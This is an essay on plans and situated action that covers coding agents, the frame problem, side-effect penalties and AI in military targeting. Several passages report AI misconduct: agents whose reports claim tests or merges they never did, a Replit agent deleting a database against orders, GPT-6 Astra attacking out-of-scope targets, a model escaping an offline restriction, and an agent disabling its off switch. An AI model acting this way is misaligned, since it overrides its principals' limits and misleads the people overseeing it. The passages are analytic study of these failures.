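Removing the four-phase plan reduced the number of bugs that each model fixed. The number fell most for DeepSeek-R1, although it had followed the plan less closely than the other models. Repeating the plan every five steps improved the results. These findings fit Suchman's view of plans as resources better than the view that a plan works like a program.

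Matching a plan is weak evidence of following it. Even when given no plan, two of the models went through most of the standard phases, presumably because they had learned this routine in training. When instructed to patch the code before reproducing the bug, Devstral-small often reproduced the bug first. GPT-5 mini tended to write a test to reproduce harder bugs but skip this step for easy ones.

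Following the plan sometimes did harm. Each model fixed some bugs only when it had no plan, and 4 to 16 of these cases per model remained after Liu and colleagues accounted for chance differences between runs. With the plan, the models had written tests that misrepresented the bug, then repeatedly patched the code without passing them. Liu and colleagues also suggest that the models may have succeeded without a plan because they had seen the correct fixes during training.

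They also found that a plan with a phase missing could be worse than no plan. This result is harder to interpret for DeepSeek-R1, because in 349 cases the model, given the shortened plan, issued badly formatted commands that the harness could not run. None of the four models is among the strongest of 2026, so the effects may differ in size for current agents.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied agents working for real developers. Of 5,851 recorded sessions, 2,646 contained both an identifiable plan and a record of actions. The agents abandoned an average of 27.7 per cent of their planned steps. How far an agent departed from its plan did not predict whether the developer later changed its code. But they compared plans and actions using only six broad types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands, so an agent that planned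 to edit one file and edited another could count as having kept to its plan.

### Accounting for the work afterwards

When a coding agent finishes, it usually writes the developer a short report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that these reports mentioned about 9 per cent of the agent's actions. A report has to omit most actions, since a typical session had 59 and a typical report made four claims. The researchers wanted to know whether the selection made the work look more like the plan.

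The index is the share of the report's sequence of actions that appears in the same order in the plan, minus the share that appears in the same order in the record of what the agent did. Suppose the plan was to read, write and run; the agent read, wrote and read again; and the report describes writing and running. The whole report matches the plan, but only half of it matches the record, so the index is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A positive index means the report is closer to the plan than to what the agent did.

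The index had a median of zero, so reports did not generally lean towards the plan. But it rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich interpret this rise as the reconstruction that Suchman described.

Part of this correlation follows from the definitions. The index can be positive only when the agent departs from the plan, because if the agent carried out every planned step in order, anything the report shares with the plan would also be in the record. Comparing each report with plans from unrelated sessions would show how much of the correlation remains after accounting for this. For now, the result only suggests that agents describe abandoned plans as if they had carried them out.

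The evidence from individual reports is clearer. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files. Another reported creating a request to merge its changes, but the record contained no command that would have done so. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could not establish how common such claims are, because the language model they used to check them was much more lenient than a person.

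The reasoning a model writes before answering can also omit something that changed its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. In cases where the model switched to the suggested answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. Both models date from early 2025, and the test is weaker evidence about long tasks that a model cannot do without writing out the steps.

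A model's account of its work sometimes describes an entirely different method from the one it used. Researchers at Anthropic traced how an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had found the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens. Like the people Suchman described, it explained what it had done by citing a recognized procedure.

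### A rhyme chosen in advance

The same researchers at Anthropic found evidence of an unwritten plan in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model added a second line ending in "rabbit". Although the model produces one word or fragment at a time, internal features for the possible rhymes "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line.

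When the researchers suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model wrote a line leading to "habit" instead. They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70 per cent of cases. However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the same thing in three families of open models. In the largest model of each family, they could predict the coming rhyme from the model's internal state at the line break. To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme, in up to 63 per cent of samples, though this figure comes from five pairs of prompts. The other models continued to rely on the last word of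 the first line rather than on the state at the line break.

*What's the plan?* (2026) distinguishes planning a final word from choosing the earlier words to lead up to it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that changing the rhyme features in larger Qwen-3 models changed the final rhyme, but the words before it did not clearly lead up to the new one. Claude seems to have both planned the final word and chosen the earlier words to lead up to it.

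Miller, Galanter and Pribram claimed that a structure inside the organism controls the order of its actions. The Anthropic experiment is unusually direct evidence for a claim of this kind, because when the researchers changed the model's internal state, its words changed too. But a target word at the end of one line is much simpler than a hierarchy of steps, and the result is about a language model rather than a person.

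### Where the comparison with Suchman breaks down

The rhyme experiments cannot confirm or refute Suchman's account, because she wrote about how people make their actions intelligible to one another, and the experiments concern computation that no participant in a conversation can see. The studies of plans and reports come closer to testing it, because developers read these texts and rely on them. But these studies compare the texts with a record of commands and do not examine how developers interpret the texts.

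Some recent theoretical work on AI uses Suchman more loosely. *Interaction-Centered Intelligence* (Davis, 2026) cites her to support the view that intelligence emerges through interaction between people and machines. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) includes situated action in a history of ideas about agency, along with Brooks's robots and Bratman's account of commitment. Both papers treat her work as part of a theory of how intelligent behaviour arises, but neither tests that theory on agents.

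Unlike a person, who can forget a plan or look at it again, an agent in a simple loop receives the plan again before every command. For such an agent, "consulting" the plan can only mean that the plan affects what the agent does next. Researchers can measure that effect by removing the plan, which they can rarely do with a person's intentions.

Evidence about misunderstanding would bear more directly on Suchman's work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a study by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 coding sessions, which identified seven recurring kinds of misalignment between developers and agents. When the records showed a problem being resolved, the developer usually had to correct the agent explicitly. Unlike Suchman's copier, an agent can read such a correction, but neither the agent nor the session records pick up what the developer mutters while working. A closer test of her account would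 therefore need video of developers at work, like her films of people at the copier.

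## The frame problem and unwanted side effects

A plan lists what an agent will do, but carrying it out may also change things the plan does not mention. AI researchers first encountered this problem in logic, where they had to state what each action does not change.

In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) tried to prove that one person could get into conversation with another by looking up a telephone number and dialling it. The proof failed at first because their premises allowed the caller's telephone to vanish during the lookup, so they had to add that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. They called the general difficulty the frame problem.

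### Five thousand things that stay the same

A frame axiom states that an action leaves a particular fact unchanged. McCarthy and Hayes calculated that n actions and m facts might require mn frame axioms, or 5,000 for 50 actions and 100 facts. Brachman and Levesque (2005) put the number at about twice that, because a program needs axioms both for true facts staying true and for false ones staying false. Almost all these axioms are too obvious to say aloud. For example, electing a new prime minister of Canada does not change the colour of an object.

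McCarthy and Hayes suggested a way to avoid stating everything that each action leaves unchanged. They proposed a convention like the one in STRIPS, in which facts belong to a "frame" and stay as they are unless the description of an action mentions them. But researchers in the logical tradition wanted a program to prove what would happen, and in ordinary logic, adding premises never invalidates a proven conclusion. *The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that this is awkward because nobody can list beforehand every exception to what an action normally does. For example, moving an object normally leaves its colour unchanged, but not if somebody moves it into a pot of paint.

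Researchers therefore turned to default rules like McCarthy's, under which a fact persists unless something shows otherwise. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published the Yale shooting problem, an example that defeated the simplest versions of these rules. Someone holding a loaded gun waits and then fires at a man. The obvious conclusion is that the man dies, so one fact, that he is alive, fails to persist. But the premises also allow the gun to become unloaded during the wait, in which case the man survives and again only one fact fails to persist. Minimizing the number of exceptions therefore gives a program no basis for choosing the first outcome over the second.

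Andrew Haas had meanwhile proposed stating which actions could have produced a given change. In an example from *Monotonic solution of the frame problem*, if a robot stops holding an object, it must have put the object down. The robot therefore keeps holding the object through every other action, and nobody has to go through those actions one by one.

Raymond Reiter turned this idea into a general recipe in 1991. For each fact F, the designer writes a single successor-state axiom:

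F(do(a, s)) ≡ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

Here do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s, γ⁺ is the condition under which a makes F true, and γ⁻ is the condition under which a makes F false. Under this axiom, F holds after an action if the action made it true, or if it already held and the action did not make it false. For example, a vase is broken after an action if the action was dropping it, or if it was already broken and the action was not repairing it. With 100 facts and 50 actions, the designer writes 100 of these axioms, plus one statement per action of when that action is possible.

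The axiom also solves the Yale shooting problem. If only firing a gun unloads it, the gun is still loaded after the wait.

Reiter's title called his method a simple solution "(Sometimes)". The method assumes that the designer knows everything that can change each fact, that actions have definite effects, and that they happen one at a time. Handling indirect effects takes extra work. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, points out that Reiter's axioms shorten the description but leave an inferential problem, because the program may still have to infer each unchanged fact separately after each action. Researchers have since dealt with many of these complications, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

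### Dennett's robots

Philosophers had by then given the frame problem a wider meaning. In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), Dennett told a story about a robot, R1, whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. R1 finds the battery on a wagon and pulls the wagon out of the room. It knows the bomb is also on the wagon, but does not work out that pulling the wagon out will bring the bomb along with the battery.

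The first robot's designers build a second, R1D1, that deduces the side effects of its actions. It has just proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is starting another proof of the same sort, when the bomb goes off. The third robot, R2D1, can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it is still outside the room, identifying thousands of irrelevant consequences in order to ignore them, when the bomb goes off.

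Reiter's method could prevent R1's mistake, because a designer can write an axiom stating that anything on a wagon moves with it. The other two robots could have all the right axioms and still run out of time. McDermott described a quicker method, the "sleeping dog" strategy, in which a program updates only what an action directly changes and leaves everything else as it was. But a robot that uses this strategy when it takes a cup from a cupboard may repeat R1's mistake by failing to update the position of the spoon in the cup.

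Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who otherwise thought of the mind as a kind of computer, called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". He thought anything a person knows might bear on anything else, so no one can mark off the relevant facts in advance. Dreyfus had a similar objection. Taking the cup out matters to someone making tea because they can now fill it, and to someone cleaning the cupboard because they can now wipe the shelf. A program would need a wider context to recognize which of these situations it was in, so the regress of rules becomes a regress of contexts. Both men thought that an efficient way to record that the walls keep their colour did not explain why people never consider the walls.

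McDermott answered that people also miss consequences, so a robot need not be perfect. Fodor accepted that thinking has to stop somewhere but replied that a designer still needs to know where. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, complains that philosophers applied the name to objections only superficially related to the original problem. He is right that there are two problems, and confusing them has made the logicians' success look either more or less important than it was, but the distinction does not make the philosophers' problem unimportant.

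Fodor also objected to the default rule itself, which relies on most things staying the same when somebody acts. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is switched on. When he switches it off, every particle in the universe stops being a fridgeon, so an enormous number of facts change. How much an action changes therefore depends on which descriptions count. The same difficulty reappeared when AI safety researchers tried to measure how much an agent changes the world.

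### The broken vase

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues imagined a robot that earns a reward for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will knock it over, because the reward does not depend on the vase. They wanted a general way to discourage such side effects, since a designer cannot attach a penalty to every object a robot might damage. The paper mentions the frame problem only in passing, as something that seems intuitively related.

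The two problems are similar in that a designer wants one general rule to cover a vast number of unmentioned facts. A planner assumes that an action changes only the facts listed among its effects, whereas a reward function does not penalize changes to the facts it omits. Solving the logicians' problem therefore does not protect the vase, because the robot in the 2016 paper may have a perfect model of the room and predict exactly where the pieces will land, and still incur no penalty for breaking it.

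Amodei and colleagues considered penalizing the agent for any difference between the world's present state and its initial state. They saw that such an agent would also try to stop changes it had not caused, and suggested instead comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind developed this idea in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018). Their penalty measures how many states the agent has put out of reach:

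penalty = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0)

The sum runs over all N possible states x. The agent is now in state s, and s′ is the state it would be in if it had done nothing at the last step. R(s, x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. The designer multiplies the penalty by a number β and subtracts the result from the task reward.

A room of six squares, in two rows of three, shows how this works. The agent starts at the top left, has to reach the top right, and loses 1 point per move. The vase is in the top middle square and breaks if the agent enters that square. For simplicity, let R be 1 if the agent can ever reach a state and 0 if it cannot.

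There are 11 states: 5 with the vase intact, since the agent cannot then be in the vase's square, and 6 with the vase broken. The agent can reach all 11 before the vase breaks and only 6 afterwards. Walking through the vase takes 2 moves and makes 5 states unreachable, so the score is −2 − β × 5/11. Going round takes 4 moves and keeps every state reachable, so the score is −4. The agent goes round if β is greater than 4.4.

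Suppose the program also records whether anyone has disturbed the dust in the bottom middle square, which the agent has to cross if it goes round. There are then 20 states, and the agent can reach 18 of them from where it starts.

| Route | Moves | States lost if the program records the vase | States lost if it also records the dust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vase | 2 | 5 of 11 | 7 of 20 |
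| Round the vase | 4 | 0 of 11 | 7 of 20 |

With the dust included, both routes have the same penalty, so the agent takes the shorter one and breaks the vase, however large β is. The designer could give the dust less weight, but somebody would then have to decide which changes matter, and the penalty was meant to make that unnecessary. Fodor's fridgeons raise the same difficulty.

Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed a related method in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). They gave the agent a set of additional goals, which could be random, and penalized it for any change in how well it could pursue them:

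penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| ÷ Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect for goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as it could. Breaking the vase changes this number for any goal that involves an intact vase. Unlike relative reachability, the method penalizes gains in this number as well as losses. An agent that disables its own off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. In a small simulated world, the penalty stopped the agent from disabling the switch, but a version that penalized only losses did not.

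Both methods prevented damage in grid worlds that the researchers had built to provoke it. Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then tested the second method in SafeLife, a much larger grid game. They reported that one random additional goal was enough to reduce side effects while the agent still did its task.

The failures depend mostly on how the agent's actions are compared with doing nothing. Suppose an agent's task is to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so if the penalty measures differences from that outcome, the agent can reduce it by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. Comparing one step at a time removes this incentive, but unless the program also looks ahead, it can miss delayed damage, such as a different vase breaking after the agent places it on the belt. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that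 an agent might build a second agent to act for it in a way that keeps the penalty low. If β is too large, the agent's safest course is to do nothing.

This work is now mainly of historical interest. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to infer what matters from the state of the world when an agent arrives. For example, an intact vase in a busy room suggests that people have been avoiding it. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues proposed rewarding an agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. Neither approach became a standard part of training language models, whose developers have relied more on human feedback, written instructions, monitoring and limits on what an agent can access.

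### Agents that exceed their authorized scope

An agent that damages something may have failed to predict the damage, may not have known that anyone would mind, or may have known both and gone ahead. Relative reachability assumes that the agent predicts accurately, and is meant to make it avoid damage without being told what matters to people.

Language models have made prediction much easier in familiar settings. R1's designers would have had to write down that objects on a wagon move with it, but a language model has learned this from text, along with the fact that people value vases more than dust. Both kinds of knowledge are incomplete, because an agent working on a computer often cannot see what else depends on a file.

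When an agent uses a computer, whether a change is acceptable often depends on whether somebody has permitted it, which comparing states of the world cannot establish. A user may have asked for a thousand files to be deleted, and reading one file without permission may be a serious breach even though it changes nothing. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who had repeatedly told it to make no changes. When asked afterwards, the agent acknowledged that it had violated his instructions. This admission is poor evidence of what the model took into account when it acted, but it shows that the model could tell that the deletion broke the instruction.

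Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports a better-controlled test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization. AISI tested OpenAI's models in a simulated security exercise, with the filters that normally block harmful cyber activity switched off. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the exercise in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. When AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed, local parts of the environment, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

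The rewritten instructions make it harder to explain these attacks as a misunderstanding. Astra also often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. This suggests it recognized that the action needed permission. An automated reply said to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, much as Garfinkel's students found advice in random answers. In some cases, though, it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person might also read "use your best judgement" as a yes. A test with a plain refusal as the reply would show more clearly whether Astra misread the answer or was looking for a way to continue.

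The figures for completed attacks also depend on both how readily a model attacks and how able it is to succeed. A weaker model might try just as often but fail. AISI found that Astra engaged in several kinds of unsanctioned activity at a higher rate than its predecessors, so greater ability is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

AISI considers the main limitation to be that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result, so evidence from outside simulations is important. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* describes an AISI exercise in July 2026 that ran 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organizations. Most of the 10 involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the rest involved GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI asked for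 caution in interpreting a single exercise, and the models were not in the form customers use. The same month, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the company Hugging Face.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), by contrast, describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes how much the improvement varies between tests. In a test that tempted models to break the rules, the failure rate fell from 55.4 per cent for Sol to zero for Astra. In realistic work environments it fell only by a factor of two or three, and less serious flags on the coding tasks were almost as common for Astra as for Sol.

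According to the post, this suggests that OpenAI trained away particular failures without changing the underlying tendency. That would also explain why Astra did worse than Sol in AISI's exercise, but so would other differences between the tests, such as the disabled filters and the kind of task. In an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that finding no failures in its tests does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere.

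OpenAI applied a similar standard to the next version and decided against releasing it. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back and did not always accurately disclose its actions. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model also sometimes relied on external tools when this was unsafe.

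Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model was also less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its scope while letting it push through obstacles. Designers of impact penalties had the same trouble choosing β, since a low value allowed damage and a high one kept the agent from doing anything useful. Unlike the grid-world agents, a language model can ask the user, but this helps only if it asks at the right moments and accepts the answer.

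Whether something counts as an obstacle also depends on who put it there and why. An agent should work around a missing file, but a blocked internet connection may be a deliberate limit. Mint reports that on 20 September another OpenAI model, which was supposed to work offline during training, got round the restriction and contacted a public chatbot. The company's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later.

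Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after it held back GPT-6.1. The company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. Removing access can limit the damage during training even if a model has not learned to stay within its scope, but customers want agents that can use the internet.

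## Situated judgement and military targeting

One of the most basic laws of war is that armed forces may attack enemy fighters but not civilians. Suchman came to argue that no machine could apply this rule lawfully on its own. Her argument goes back to disputes in the 1980s about computers and nuclear war.

### Programs that meet their specifications

In October 1981, computer scientists at Xerox's Palo Alto centre and Stanford University formed an electronic discussion group. Stanford University Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Records, 1980-2007* explains that the group created Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) the next year, largely out of concern about computers in war. Suchman was a founding member. Finn and DuPont's history of the organization describes its early arguments as mainly technical. Members studied military plans and pointed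 out what computers could not be relied on to do.

They had two large programmes to study. Under the Strategic Computing Initiative, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA planned an autonomous vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a system for managing battles at sea. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which President Reagan proposed in 1983, was meant to be a computer-controlled system for shooting down Soviet nuclear missiles.

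Some computer scientists hoped to make such software safe by proving it correct. Brian Cantwell Smith, a CPSR member who worked at Xerox, explained in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) why a proof would not be enough. He began with a false alarm in 1960, when a new warning station in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles. The officers who met to assess the threat doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York. The radar had picked up the rising moon, which its designers had not allowed for.

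A proof of correctness shows that a program satisfies its specification, a formal description of what the program should do. Suppose the specification asks for two numbers, A and B, whose product is a given number C. A program that receives 14 and returns 1 and 14 satisfies it, although the designer wanted 2 and 7. If the designer rules out 1, the program can still return −1 and −14. Smith proposed calling such proofs "relative consistency", because they compare two descriptions that both depend on the designer's model of the world. Neither a proof nor a simulation built from the same model would have revealed that the model in Greenland omitted the moon.

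In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), David Parnas reached a similar conclusion from experience. He had worked on software for military aircraft and did not object to weapons research, but he resigned from the panel advising on SDI's computers. He wrote that military software becomes reliable through use and repair. Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter, and trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam still had debugging notes on their walls. Nobody could test SDI's software in a realistic nuclear attack or repair it during one, and the enemy could change its missiles and decoys beforehand. Parnas did not expect AI to help, because expert systems copied the rules of human experts and he doubted that anyone could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy.

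In a letter, John McCarthy (1985) accused the critics of going beyond their competence to support the campaign against SDI. In *Computing for SDI* (1985), he wrote that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. This may be true, but a verified program could still mistake the moon for missiles. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found a significant probability that SDI's software would cause a catastrophic failure. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* disputed this finding. The United States never built the full system, so neither side could test its prediction.

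Smith thought that people are also subject to the limits of models, and he was just as uneasy about giving a person a few seconds to decide on a nuclear strike. The officers in 1960 had time to talk, and they could use a fact about the Soviet leader's travels that the warning system did not represent.

### Pengi's military readers

The armed forces also took an interest in alternatives to planning. Agre had paid for much of his graduate work with a fellowship from a foundation that supported military research, though it left him free to read phenomenology. He thought Pengi had gained some of its readers because of military interest in battlefield robots. That interest also changed the language of AI research. DARPA and AI researchers soon agreed that they needed "autonomous agents" and "reactive planning", and military phrases about uncertain and changing environments became common in papers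 on planning. Agre wondered whether changes in military thinking had influenced his own work without his noticing, and said he could not know.

Pengi's history shows that a theory of situated action can be useful to weapons builders as well as to their critics. On a confused battlefield, an army wants a machine that responds to circumstances instead of following a fixed plan, but that ability does not show that the machine can judge whom it may lawfully attack.

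### The argument to the United Nations

Suchman's *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (2016) addressed this question for diplomats in Geneva who were discussing lethal autonomous weapons under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It defined lethal autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, select and attack human targets without further human intervention. The definition covered attacks on occupied buildings and vehicles, but not defences against unmanned devices such as incoming missiles.

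Her argument was about situational awareness, which in military usage means understanding the circumstances well enough to judge which actions are lawful.

1. The law requires anyone who attacks to distinguish combatants from civilians.
2. Applying this rule takes judgement in the particular situation, which the rule itself cannot fully specify.
3. A machine can act on its own only if its designers specify, unambiguously and in advance, the conditions for each action.
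4. Nobody has a definition of a civilian that a designer could turn into a program for recognizing one.
5. Therefore an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the law, and states should prohibit it.

The legal requirement is undisputed, but it applies to the armed forces as a whole, not to each weapon. A commander might meet it by using an autonomous weapon only where there are no civilians, for example against warships far out at sea. Suchman replied that the boundaries of combat zones are increasingly unclear. This is a good answer for a war fought in towns by people without uniforms, but it does not cover every possible use of autonomous weapons.

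She sees plans as resources, and her claim about judgement extends this view to military orders, which can be usefully vague if soldiers are competent to interpret them. Smith had made a similar point about soldiers, whom a court martial can punish for obeying an order to murder civilians. Her claim is convincing as an account of what the law expects from people, but it does not establish that a machine would have to reach the same decisions in the same way.

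The claim that designers must specify the conditions in advance is the weakest part of the argument. It fits STRIPS, whose designers wrote out the preconditions of every action, but nobody writes down the conditions under which a trained neural network identifies a truck. Suchman replied in a footnote that learning algorithms still depend on data in specified formats and cannot take in an open-ended range of information.

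The footnote describes a serious limit for a network that receives only video from a drone. Suppose the video shows men digging beside a road at night. A soldier on the ground could ask a neighbour whether a water pipe had burst, but the network has only the video. The footnote is less convincing for current models, which can combine video, speech and written reports without anyone listing beforehand which details matter. A pilot is also limited to what the aircraft's sensors and the radio provide.

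Designers of learned systems still decide in advance which training examples to use, how to label them and how confident the system must be before it acts. They also face Parnas's difficulty in a new form, because they have no complete specification against which to check what the network has learned. Good results on recordings of past battles are weak evidence that the system will work against an enemy who is trying to deceive it.

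The lack of a positive definition of a civilian raises a similar problem. Suchman noted that the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines civilians negatively, as people who are not combatants. Under the protocol, someone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, and civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. A man with a rifle may be a fighter or may be guarding his sheep. A network can learn to classify such cases without a definition, but it needs examples that somebody has already classified correctly.

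Suchman's premises therefore support a more cautious conclusion than hers. She called lawful target selection by machines "at best an unsolved problem" and said she thought it unsolvable. The difficulties of labelling and testing are good reasons to regard the problem as unsolved, and to expect those who want such weapons to prove that they work, as she also demanded. But these difficulties do not show that no learned system could ever select targets lawfully.

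### Precision and valid identification

*Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, a later article by Suchman, separated two meanings of accuracy. The first is precision, or whether a missile hits the place it was aimed at. The second is whether the person there was a lawful target, which a more precise missile does not settle. This repeats the distinction Parnas and Smith had made between meeting a specification and working in the world.

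Suchman's main example was Project Maven, which the Pentagon announced in 2017 to help analysts cope with the enormous quantity of drone video. Workers labelled about 150,000 images by hand, using 38 categories, and engineers used the images to train programs to detect objects. Google worked on the project, but after its employees protested, it said in 2018 that it would not renew the contract. Suchman asked what makes something an "ISIS pickup truck", a phrase from press reports about the project. A program can learn what a pickup truck looks like from above, but the images may not show who owns the truck or what they are using it for.

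She also cited figures from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism on American drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015:

| How the Bureau classified the dead | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 190 | 5.7% |
| Other civilians | 534 | 16.0% |
| High-profile targets | 52 | 1.6% |
| Others | 2,565 | 76.8% |
| Total | 3,341 | |

The last group may include many low-ranking fighters, so it is not a count of mistakes. But it means the public cannot tell whether most of those killed were lawful targets, however accurate the missiles were. All of these strikes took place before Maven existed, so they show how people using drones identified targets and provide little evidence about whether AI makes identification better or worse.

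### Lavender

The best-known reports of AI in targeting concern Israel's war in Gaza, which followed the Hamas attack of October 2023. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described a system called Lavender, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Suchman summarizes his account in *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* (2025). Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how closely their data resembled that of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It marked about 37,000 people as probable militants. One officer said he spent roughly 20 seconds on each, mainly to check that the target was male.

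Abraham's sources also said that a sample check had found Lavender wrong about 10 per cent of the time. If that rate held for everyone it marked, about 3,700 people were wrongly on the list. One source said that the training data had included civil defence workers, whose communication patterns might resemble those of fighters. If so, a civilian could match the label perfectly.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently to verify that an attack would be lawful. The figures come from anonymous officers, and outsiders cannot check them against military records. In both accounts a person approved the target, but the accounts differ on how much that person examined first.

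Even a good classifier can produce many false matches when it searches a whole population. Suppose 20,000 of a million people are fighters. A program that detects 90 per cent of fighters and wrongly marks only 1 per cent of everyone else will mark 18,000 fighters and 9,800 other people, so about 35 per cent of those it marks are not fighters. An analyst with 20 seconds and no information beyond what the program used has little chance of identifying the people wrongly marked. The analyst may still take the blame for the program's mistakes, a position that the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

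### The case for machines

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until somebody shoots at it, and it does not get angry when a comrade dies. Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey in which about a tenth of the soldiers and marines questioned in Iraq reported mistreating civilians. He proposed an "ethical governor", a program that blocks an attack unless the robot's orders require it and no legal rule forbids it.

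This is a strong argument about restraint, because human soldiers do commit crimes out of fear and revenge. But the governor can apply a rule against shooting civilians only after another part of the system has classified the people in front of it. Arkin's proposal therefore depends on solving the problem Suchman identified. If a robot waits, its mistakes do less harm, which partly answers her. But waiting does not help it determine whether a distant house is a headquarters.

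Robert Work, the Pentagon official who had launched Maven, said in 2021 that misidentified targets were the largest cause of unintended attacks and that AI should reduce such errors. He called this an unproven hypothesis but thought pursuing it was a moral imperative. Suchman calls the hypothesis a leap of faith, because the systems learn from the same classifications that people already use.

Both could be right about different kinds of error. Suppose three analysts label each image, and each is independently wrong in 10 per cent of cases. The majority is then wrong in only 2.8 per cent, and a program trained on majority labels could do better than any one analyst. But if all three assume that every man with a rifle is a fighter, they will agree on the same wrong answer and the program will learn it. AI could reduce mistakes caused by tiredness while preserving those caused by shared assumptions.

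Work's hypothesis can be tested if someone independently establishes who was at the scene of each strike. Suchman describes how the journalist Azmat Khan examined more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian deaths and found that the military repeatedly failed to detect civilians or to investigate on the ground. Without such investigations, nobody can measure how often people misidentify targets or whether AI makes a difference.

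The sociologist Anthony King also doubts that machines are replacing soldiers' judgement. In *AI, Automation, and War* (2025), he found that armed forces use AI mainly to process data for people who plan operations and choose targets. If he is right, Suchman's 2016 argument concerns a kind of weapon not yet central to how armies fight. Her distinction between precision and valid identification still applies, because the people who choose targets depend on what the software shows them.

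### Iran and the weapons talks

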